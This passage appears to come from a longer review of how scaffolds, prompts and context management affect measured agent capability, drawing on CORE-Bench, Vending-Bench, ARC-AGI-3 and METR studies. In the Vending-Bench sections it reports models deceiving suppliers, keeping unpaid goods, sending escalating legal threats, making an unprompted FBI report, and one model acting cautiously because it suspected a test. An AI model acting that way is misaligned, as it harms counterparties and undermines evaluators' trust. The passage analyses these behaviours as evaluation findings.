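The statistical support for the rule is also weaker than the paper suggests. In a check that allows for there being only six benchmarks, the most reliable result is that teams do better on tasks where a single agent does well. This is unsurprising and isn't evidence that extra agents help less on such tasks. The same check did not confirm the estimate that directly measures whether they help less.

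Kim and colleagues report that the rule matched the results for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But each score comes from only 20 tasks and is uncertain by about 20 points either way. If a single agent does well by luck, the teams will tend to look worse by comparison, which would make the rule seem right even if it were false.

The study used the same prompts for every system, which makes the comparison fairer but may not show what a specialised team can do. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a team of agents designed to fix software bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team solved 62.2% of the 731 problems in SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 43.7% for the single-agent scaffold SWE-agent, a difference of 135 problems, which is far too many to be chance.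 The paper gives no cost for the SWE-agent result, so that result may come from the public leaderboard instead of a matched run. With a different model on SWE-bench Verified, the gain was only 3.6 points.

### The same scaffold with different models

One of the best-known large effects comes from CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce certain results of a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. The benchmark's team built a standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models under the same conditions. In December 2025, the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code. The Claude Code result rose to 95% after the team fixed grading errors.

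Only the first 36 points of that rise are due to the scaffold. The corrections came from checking Opus 4.5's answers in Claude Code, so the note doesn't show what CORE-Agent would have scored if its answers had been checked the same way. The scaffold's effect also varied between models. Sonnet 4.5 improved from 44% in CORE-Agent to 62% in Claude Code, but Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent.

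Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later repeated the comparison on a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks. They had fixed or removed tasks with wrong answers and tasks that allowed shortcuts, and added ten new ones:

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
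| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex) |

The gap between Claude Code and CORE-Agent for Opus 4.5 had shrunk from 36 points to less than 8, or three tasks. It isn't clear how much of the drop is due to better grading, different tasks or other changes. Opus 4.5 also ran with extended thinking in Claude Code but without it in CORE-Agent. For Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent was three tasks ahead.

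GPT-5.4's scores with CORE-Agent and Codex differ by 44 points, which is too much to be chance. Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent, so it can't simply be a bad scaffold and must suit some models much better than others. More than half of all failures with CORE-Agent involved the wrong metric or a wrong calculation, while failures with OpenCode were mostly timeouts, missing software dependencies and runs where the agent gave up.

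The note suggests that developers may train their models to work well in their own scaffolds, and that detailed instructions written for weaker models may get in the way of stronger ones. Either could make a scaffold's average effect small while its effect on a particular model is large. A tester who tried only CORE-Agent would have underestimated GPT-5.4 by almost half.

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether sub-agents helped GPT-5.4 in Codex. The model solved 37 of the 39 tasks without them and 36 to 38 when it could run up to one, three, six or nine at once. With scores this close to the maximum, the benchmark can't show whether sub-agents would help on harder tasks.

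### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

A capable model might need less help from its scaffold because it can plan and check its own work. Scores on SWE-benchVerified give this some support. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% in a minimal scaffold and 63.2% in one with more tools. It lists the newer Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% in the minimal scaffold and 76.2% in its developer's own.

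The fuller scaffold removed 22% of Claude's failures, while Google's removed about 8% of Gemini's, so the higher starting score doesn't fully explain the smaller gain. But the results come from different sources, whose settings may not match, and two models from different companies can't establish a trend.

Starace tested the idea directly on GAIA, the benchmark of assistant tasks, having published the hypothesis before collecting the data. The gaps between the best and worst of the three scaffolds, excluding runs affected by the software defect, were:

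| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Among the Claude models, the gap shrinks with capability on the easier Level 1 tasks, though this may partly be a ceiling effect because the strongest models scored over 80%. The gap does not shrink with capability on the harder Level 2 tasks, which contradicts the hypothesis for these models, although GPT-5.5 was far less sensitive than Opus 4.7.

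Much of Opus 4.7's large gap is probably due to ReAct's different tools, which did not include a text editor. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor shared one set of tools, and their estimated advantages over ReAct were nearly equal for this model.

Results from other models are cleaner evidence that scaffold structure matters. At Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater, using the same tools. Planner-then-executor was also cheaper. At Level 1, the same design clearly hurt Haiku 4.5, which scored only 22.6%. Perhaps Haiku wrote poor plans and then followed them, though Starace did not test this.

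Starace also found that, on the harder tasks, agents in the two structured scaffolds recovered from errors more often than ReAct agents. Of the attempts with at least one failed tool call, 57% ended with a correct answer under Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% under planner-then-executor, compared with 38% under ReAct. This may not be a separate benefit, because a scaffold that solves more tasks overall will usually solve more of those in which a tool call fails.

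### Combining scaffolds and improving them automatically

Different scaffolds can solve different tasks with the same model. In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared five scaffolds for GPT-4o on the 300 software bugs of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 bugs, but the five together solved 184. Only 52 bugs were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the model could have fixed 37 more bugs than it did with the best scaffold.

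Those 37 bugs show that GPT-4o could sometimes solve more than it did in its best single result, but the scaffolds may not have caused the difference, because using five scaffolds also gives the model five attempts. For example, a single scaffold that always solves 110 bugs and solves each of another 74 half of the time would solve 147 on average in one run, and about 182 at least once in five runs. Repeated runs of the best scaffold would have shown how much of the gain came from using different scaffolds.

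Hao and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.5 improve the scaffold of a weaker model, GPT-5 mini. Opus read the records of GPT-5 mini's runs on about 20 practice tasks per domain and edited its prompts, tools and stored notes. One new rule required the agent to test its statistical models on data it hadn't used to train them. The agent could already do this but often didn't without an instruction.

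On new tasks, the average score over 13 test sets was 66.2%, compared with 59.3% for a scaffold using chain of thought and 60.6% for the best competing method. Scores rose from 62% to 77% on programming tasks with the NumPy library and from 81% to 93% on algebra. They rose by less than two points on software bugs from two large projects, and for one of those projects the increase was equivalent to one task.

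Part of the improvement seems to depend on the stronger model's knowledge. When GPT-5 mini was used to improve its own scaffold in the same way, the resulting scaffolds performed worse than human-designed ones in most domains.

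## Long-horizon coherence: memory, accumulated errors and context

A scaffold also determines how much of a model's own history is available to it. A language model retains nothing between calls, so its earlier actions affect its next one only if the scaffold puts a record of them in the prompt. The prompt's maximum length is called the context window, and a long run can produce far more text than fits in it.

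Long-horizon coherence means keeping to a goal and to correct records over hundreds or thousands of steps. If the record of an order drops out of the prompt, the model may place the order again. It may also spend the rest of a run on a side problem, even when the original goal is still in the prompt. A mistake that stays in the record can keep causing errors, because the model may build on it or imitate it in later steps. A longer memory helps prevent lost records but also preserves mistakes.

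The usual remedies differ mainly in what they discard:

| Remedy | What the model still sees | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling truncation | The newest messages | Everything older, however important |
| Notes | Recent messages and any notes it looks up | Whatever it didn't write down or never looks up |
| Summary, or context compaction | Recent messages and a shorter version of the rest | Details, and often the evidence for a conclusion |
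| Reset | The task, sometimes with notes | The whole conversation, including its mistakes |

A summary can make an error worse if it states a mistaken guess as fact and leaves out the observation that would have exposed it. Resetting the context removes the error, but also everything else the model had learned.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests coherence on a simulated business in which each step is easy. The model starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine, and must find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the cash. It can send emails, search the web, and check its storage and bank balance. A sub-agent does the physical work, such as filling the machine. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from prices, product range, season and weather.

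A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens, but the model sees only the last 30,000. To make up for this, it can save information in a scratchpad and two databases. Each model had five runs, with a score equal to its cash plus the value of unsold stock:

| Model | Average net worth | Lowest | Days until sales stopped | Days until memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
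| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

One person, who had five hours and no previous knowledge of the task, finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged far more, but it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one. Net worth partly hides such failures. Sonnet's lowest score was only $24 below the starting balance, and it was higher than the average for GPT-4o, which sold 258 items per run.

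Most failures began when the model tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the model told the sub-agent to fill the machine on the morning of that date. The goods arrived later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a crime. For about 1,300 messages in its worst run, o3-mini described its tool calls in words instead of making them.

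The notes didn't prevent this. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one back, although writing them may have helped the way chain of thought does.

Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with different memory sizes. It did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, which suggests that old text hurt its performance. But only two of the five runs with the standard memory made a profit, so one or two lucky runs could change the ranking of the memory sizes.

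They then asked whether breakdowns coincide with a full memory. Across the nine models, the correlation between the last two columns of the table is 0.167, and they conclude that a growing input can't be the only cause. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, however, the correlation is 0.81, and that model's row may come from a single run, since its average and lowest scores are identical. The higher figure doesn't prove that a growing input is the only cause, because a model that takes more actions per simulated day both fills its memory and reaches the limit of 2,000 messages in fewer days.

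Once the memory here is full, old messages also begin to drop out. Seven of the nine models stopped selling, on average, after that point, which is consistent with lost records being part of the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped long before it, so a larger memory would not have prevented their failures. In one run, Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and then sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats every day.

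### A full year in 2026

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, runs for a simulated year and scores models only on their final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, it adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 led with just over $8,000. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that by late September GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235.

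The spread between runs matters more for coherence than the averages. The leaderboard lists ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra and ±$2,094 for Claude Opus 5, over five runs each. If one of a model's five runs had ended near zero, even the standard error would be about $3,900 for Astra and $2,800 for Opus 5, so it seems that none of them collapsed completely. In the original test, by contrast, every model had at least one run that ended below its starting balance.

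A lower balance among the newer models may not mean less coherence. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 all deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Caution can also lower a balance. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese summary of another Andon Labs post, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth after suspecting all year that it was in a test and placing only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, notes more generally that one can learn little from final results about why an agent succeeds or fails.

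### Errors that make further errors likelier

Running a business involves planning, bargaining and memory at once. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* isolates the execution of steps by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to many five-letter words. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

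Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy per step fell over a run, which could have been because the prompt grew longer or because it contained mistakes.

To separate these, the experimenters replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, three models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The paper calls this self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so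 a history full of wrong sums makes further wrong sums more likely.

Prompting did little to stop models from making more errors after a history that contained mistakes. This happened even when they wrote a chain of thought. Telling Gemma 3 models to recheck the total on every turn helped at first, but the extra text filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without the instruction. The same instruction made almost no difference for Qwen3 reasoning models, partly because they made new mistakes while rechecking. A majority vote that used as many tokens as a chain of thought brought only a marginal gain.

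Changing the scaffold to show the model only the most recent turns worked better, and Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for much longer. This sliding window loses nothing important here because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs, but in the vending business it could remove the record of an unpaid bill.

Trained reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for a correct result instead of a plausible continuation. Another possible explanation is that the setup removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked out each turn afresh. In their transcripts, they didn't refer back to old answers. The experiment wasn't enough to separate these two explanations.

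To measure how much a model can do in a single turn, the experimenters found the longest list of words it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, fell below that threshold with more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the constant-error model, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 9,750 steps.

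It is less clear how often self-conditioning causes failures in ordinary agent work. The experimenters estimate from annotated transcripts that something similar contributed to 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a household one. However, their categories include misjudged progress and overlong plans, which can have other causes.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

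A model's earlier answers can hurt its performance even in a very short conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, a school mathematics problem might begin by asking how long someone needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and later messages would give the number of snowballs he makes per hour, the number he wants and the rate at which they melt.

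Across 15 models and six tasks, splitting an instruction over several turns lowered scores by an average of 39% compared with giving the complete instruction at once. Scores fell even though the model could attempt an answer on every turn and the conversation ended as soon as one was right. When models received the reworded pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

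Models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on it after the missing facts arrived. The best tenth of conversations scored only 16% lower than before, but the gap between good and bad conversations more than doubled. Two messages were enough to produce the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so a full context window can't be the cause.

Laban and colleagues tested two remedies that a scaffold could apply. "Recap" repeats all the user's information in one extra message at the end. "Snowball" repeats everything revealed so far on every turn. On four of the tasks, the average scores were:

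| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces at once, as a list | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| One piece per turn, with snowball | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Recap recovered 52% of the loss for GPT-4o and 44% for GPT-4o mini. Some of this recovery may come from the extra attempt, and a real scaffold couldn't identify the last message. Snowball recovered 18% and 31%, although the paper reports a range of 15–20%.

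With both recap and the plain list, the model's final prompt contains all the user's information in one place. Recap also includes the earlier conversation, and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with it than with the plain list. A scaffold that collected the user's messages and started a new conversation would produce nearly the same prompt as the plain list, so it might recover over 90% of the loss if the task didn't depend on the model's earlier replies.

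The reasoning models o3, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61% of their original scores, about the same as the other models, although reasoning had protected models on the running totals. Their replies were longer, and Laban and colleagues found that longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. Each turn of the running totals was complete in itself, so a model could safely ignore its old answers, but here it had to combine the user's earlier messages while disregarding its own guesses.

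*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the loss comes from a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a missing capability, and reports a method that greatly reduces it. The high scores for the plain list support this explanation. The models Laban tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the loss may be smaller in current models.

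### Context management on ARC-AGI-3

The largest measured effect of managing context comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no instructions. An agent has to find out what its actions do, infer the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games. The score depends on the levels completed and the number of actions used, compared with a human baseline.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation behind the benchmark reports results for the same model in two scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compacts the conversation when it gets long. The percentages at each reasoning setting were:

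| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best setting for each harness. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. Extra computation doesn't explain the gap, since the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on games that both harnesses solved. It used fewer because the model didn't have to work out the rules again.

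The score rises by more than 61 points even in the row for no reasoning, which suggests that preserved reasoning isn't the whole explanation. If that setting really turns hidden reasoning off, there is none to preserve, and most of the rise would have to come from how the Provider Adapter keeps and compacts the rest of the conversation. The model's thinking would also have gone into text that the Standard harness kept, which might explain why the model did better in that harness with no reasoning than with a little.

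OpenAI had found a similar problem two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves but not the plans behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and replacing truncation with compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The published scores come from changing both settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

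ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare companies, and expects a future general intelligence to manage without special memory features. That is a reasonable standard for a ranking, but the higher score is the relevant one for estimating an elicitation gap, because both harnesses use the same weights. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims an even larger gain for Claude Opus 5, from an official 30.16% to 99.95% in its own harness, but this is a vendor's figure for its own product.

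### An instruction to stop and report

Much smaller changes can also help. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran OpenAI's Codex agent with two versions of one instruction. The baseline told it to keep working until it had finished. The other told it to stop and report whenever it met a problem or was unsure how to proceed. After each report, which nobody read, a short program resumed the same conversation, reminded the agent of its goal and suggested rereading the task description if necessary.

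On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Rodionov also tested two scaffolds with rules specific to the benchmark. One added to the stop-and-report agent a script that restarted a level after the game was lost. The other was a specialised agent that also sorted its records by level and attempt and had to maintain a written description of how the game worked. The average scores were:

| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
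|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

Rodionov developed the stop-and-report instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so results on other tasks better test whether it generalises. On 106 mazes, it raised the average score in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points. On Terminal-Bench, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. With 89 tasks, that is one or two tasks per run, which could easily be chance. Command-line tasks come with a stated goal and usually return an error message when something fails, so pausing to reread the description may help less.

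The scripted restarts gave the agent no new information, since the task description already said when to restart, and the agent could do so itself. Having a program make that one decision closed between 34% and 60% of the gap to the specialised agent. Better scores came with higher costs in every row, and the restarts tripled the cost for GPT-5.5 at high effort. Some of the gains may therefore come from extra computation, or from runs that lasted longer because they got further.

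More experience in the context didn't reliably help. In another test, the agent solved seven tutorial mazes before the scored one. This lowered GPT-5.5's score in both versions and at both reasoning settings, by up to 8.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about two points at extra high effort, but the effect at maximum effort was smaller and mixed.

### Is coherence a low-gain task?

On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 13.3% in the official harness, 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, and 89.6% in Rodionov's baseline agent. That agent could also write programs and save files, and the conditions differed in other ways, so only the 25 points between 13.3% and 38.3% can be attributed to context management. That is still one of the largest gains from a scaffold with fixed weights in the literature, so coherence can't be treated as a low-gain task in general.

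How much a new scaffold helps depends on what information the original one left out. METR found no significant difference between commercial coding agents and its own scaffolds, but the simple loop in that comparison already gave the model a record of its past actions. A new scaffold should help much more when the original deletes information the model needs.

Prompting and scaffolding do little to fix some failures of coherence. Claude 3.5 Haiku's run failed because the model never rechecked its stock, which more memory would not have corrected. Telling models to recheck their running totals barely helped, while training them to reason removed the self-conditioning. A scaffold can keep the right facts in a model's context or remove its old mistakes, but a model that misreads a fact in its context probably needs better training.

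## When a negative result means the elicitation gap is small

A flat score doesn't show by itself whether a model needs more training or just a better prompt or scaffold. Anyone who concludes from it that little untapped capability remains is relying on four premises:

1. The methods tried produced no gain.
2. The test could have detected a gain.
3. The methods tried represent what is available.
4. The model fails because it lacks the capability, not because it fails to express it.

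The first three support a conclusion about known methods. A claim about every possible prompt and scaffold also needs the fourth, because someone may still find a new prompt.

A measured gain of zero doesn't show that a method is ineffective, because the baseline may already include it. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained only about three points from an instruction to think step by step, but they wrote out their steps with or without it. A test also can't show a large gain when the baseline leaves little room to improve. GPT-5.4 solved 37 of 39 CORE-Bench tasks without sub-agents, so sub-agents could have added two tasks at most.

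The third premise fails surprisingly often. GPT-4 scored below 9% with five of the seven prompts that Stechly and colleagues tried on table-to-stack problems. A tester who tried only those five would have reported a small gap, but the other two prompts explained how to build a tower and raised the score above 50%.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because the same score can result from a missing capability or an unexpressed one. GPT-3's failure on large multiplication problems is some of the best evidence for a missing capability, because it persisted after fine-tuning on 1.8 million smaller problems. Probes of a model's hidden states, like those in Huang's planning study, are weaker evidence.

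### A small gap for scaffolds can be a large gap for training

METR (2024) compared the effects of further training and better scaffolds on GPT-4, using 195 tasks that included programming, repairing servers, answering science questions and making rough numerical estimates. In a simple agent that could run commands and Python code, the model scored 5% with pretraining alone and 30% with the further training OpenAI had done by June 2023.

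METR then tried to raise the 30% score without retraining the model that proposed the actions. METR improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at every step and a reward model chose one. The score rose to 38%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, so prompts and tools alone may have added less than eight percentage points.

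OpenAI's training therefore added about 26 points before rounding, and METR's scaffolding added about 8. The first figure may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. The second could be too high or too low, because each score has a margin of error of about six points. If the errors are independent, the data are compatible with a gain of up to 16 points. METR also left out some obvious methods, such as fine-tuning the model on human demonstrations, and expected "substantial headroom to remain".

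Davidson and colleagues had reported much larger gains a few months earlier, in 2023. They expressed each one as a compute-equivalent gain, a multiple of training computation. Separating the methods that leave the model's weights alone from those that don't gives a clearer picture than the overall range:

| Method | Does it train anything? | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | No | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark; less on others |
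| Chain of thought | No | Over 9 on many benchmarks |
| LATS, an agent that searches among candidate solutions | No | Over 10 on HumanEval |
| A verifier choosing among 100 solutions | The verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | The model | Over 67 on mathematics, about 5 on other science benchmarks |
| Training to follow instructions | The model | Over 3,900 on human preference; none on many language benchmarks |

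METR's result can also be expressed, roughly, as a multiple of training computation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about 10 times as much training computation as GPT-3.5, and METR found that moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised scores by about 26 points, about as much as OpenAI's further training did. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of computation, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying computation by 10^(8/26), or about 2. Even a 16-point gain would be equivalent to multiplying it by only about 4, which is less than the gain from most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

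The two studies started from different baselines. METR improved a model OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions and use tools, while many of the gains in the survey come from older models without that training. Davidson and colleagues also note that their figure for chain of thought is too high. The largest model in that comparison, PaLM 540B, had too little training data for its size, which made extra computation look less valuable than it was. Their estimates based on another family of models were much lower.

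### Has training absorbed what scaffolds used to add?

Some people think developers now build most of the gains from prompting and scaffolding into the model. Chain of thought is the clearest example. For scaffolds, the best evidence is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which found no significant advantage for the developers' own scaffolds over METR's default ones. A commenter on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* goes further and guesses that companies selling coding scaffolds couldn't raise SWE-bench scores by more than the gap between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, even if they tried, but cites no experiment.

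Two results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that scaffolds no longer matter. GPT-5.4's CORE-Bench scores differed by 44 points between two scaffolds, and keeping a model's reasoning and compacting its history raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 25 points. Both results mainly show how much a poorly suited scaffold can lower a score. They are weaker evidence that an ingenious scaffold would do much better than a good one.

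In 2024, METR found that two poorly suited open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its simplest agent with the same model. A tester who tried only those two would have concluded that scaffolding did not help GPT-4.

The claim that training has absorbed the gains is most plausible for tasks like those developers train on, such as software engineering. Dangerous tasks may be further from that training. METR raised this possibility in 2024 as a reason its 8-point figure might be too low for the capabilities that matter most to safety.

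### How far can published negative results be trusted?

Published failures are weak evidence about current models if researchers mostly test old ones with poor settings. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, to measure how far each paper's best model was behind the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

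That estimate depends on guessed dates, because only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the date of testing. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The work in those papers may have been done more carefully than average, but this smaller figure doesn't depend on the 180-day assumption.

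Only some of the evidence in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit is relevant to elicitation. Testing an old model doesn't create an elicitation gap, because the old model has different weights. The evidence on settings is more relevant. Of the 3,052 papers for which the comparison was possible, only 36 disclosed every setting that applied to their main model, including tools, scaffolding and reasoning. But undisclosed settings aren't necessarily bad, and Gringras and Salahshoor don't claim that any particular result would change with better elicitation.

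One analysis found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was −0.29 index points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20. Outdated models therefore don't seem to be a weakness specific to papers with negative conclusions.

To show how poor choices could add up, one illustration in the audit starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applies nine downgrades, ending at 9.9%. Small losses can compound substantially, since nine independent downgrades that each kept 90% of the score would leave only 39% of it. But four of the nine steps, those for reasoning, model tier, scaffold and tools, also involve switching to a different model. Those four steps alone reduce the score to 29% of its original value. The drop from 80.8% to 9.9% is therefore much larger than any elicitation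 gap it could demonstrate for Opus 4.6.

### Drawing out a capability or supplying it

A large gain from a scaffold doesn't prove that the model had untapped capability either, since the scaffold itself may solve the tasks. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one model, the builder, write a scaffold for a weaker one, usually GPT-5.4 mini. The tasks came from four theory-of-mind benchmarks, with questions about what the people in a story know, believe or want. Each builder worked in a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex and could test its ideas on 195 questions with known answers. The experimenters then scored the finished scaffold on 3,900 questions.

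With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 48.8%. Scaffolds it built for itself added 17 points on average in one coding agent and 22 in another. Scaffolds built by other models added 31 and 27 points in the same two agents, and the best of these raised the score to 91.2%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 built much better scaffolds than GPT-5.4 mini, but Codex 5.3 did no better than GPT-5.4 mini, and Grok 0.1 did worse.

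Many of the best scaffolds answered most questions with ordinary program code and never passed them to GPT-5.4 mini:

| Builder and coding agent | Questions answered by code or fixed rules | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex (best run) | 86% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 100% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 46% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini in Codex (three runs) | 31–75% | 60.5–74.9% |

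The Opus 4.7 scaffold would have scored about the same with any other model in place of GPT-5.4 mini, or with none. Its 87.9% is evidence that Opus 4.7 can write a program to solve these benchmarks, not that GPT-5.4 mini has hidden capabilities. An evaluator can check for this by swapping in a much weaker model. If the score hardly changes, it must come from the scaffold.

The Sonnet 4.6 scaffold is better evidence of untapped capability, because GPT-5.4 mini answered more than half of the questions itself. Even if the code made no mistakes on the others, the model must have been right on roughly three-quarters of the questions it answered. Sonnet's prompts may have supplied the method, as the tower-building prompts did for GPT-4, but GPT-5.4 mini still had to carry it out.

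GPT-5.4 mini's own scaffolds also used code. Because that code came from the same weights, the gain of 17 to 22 points is a fair estimate of an elicitation gap if testers allow scaffolds, code and 195 labelled examples. Part of the gain may come from answer formatting. On one benchmark with two options per question, the plain prompt scored 41.2%, which is worse than guessing, so the scoring program may have been unable to read some answers. Every scaffold enforced an answer format, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from formatting alone.

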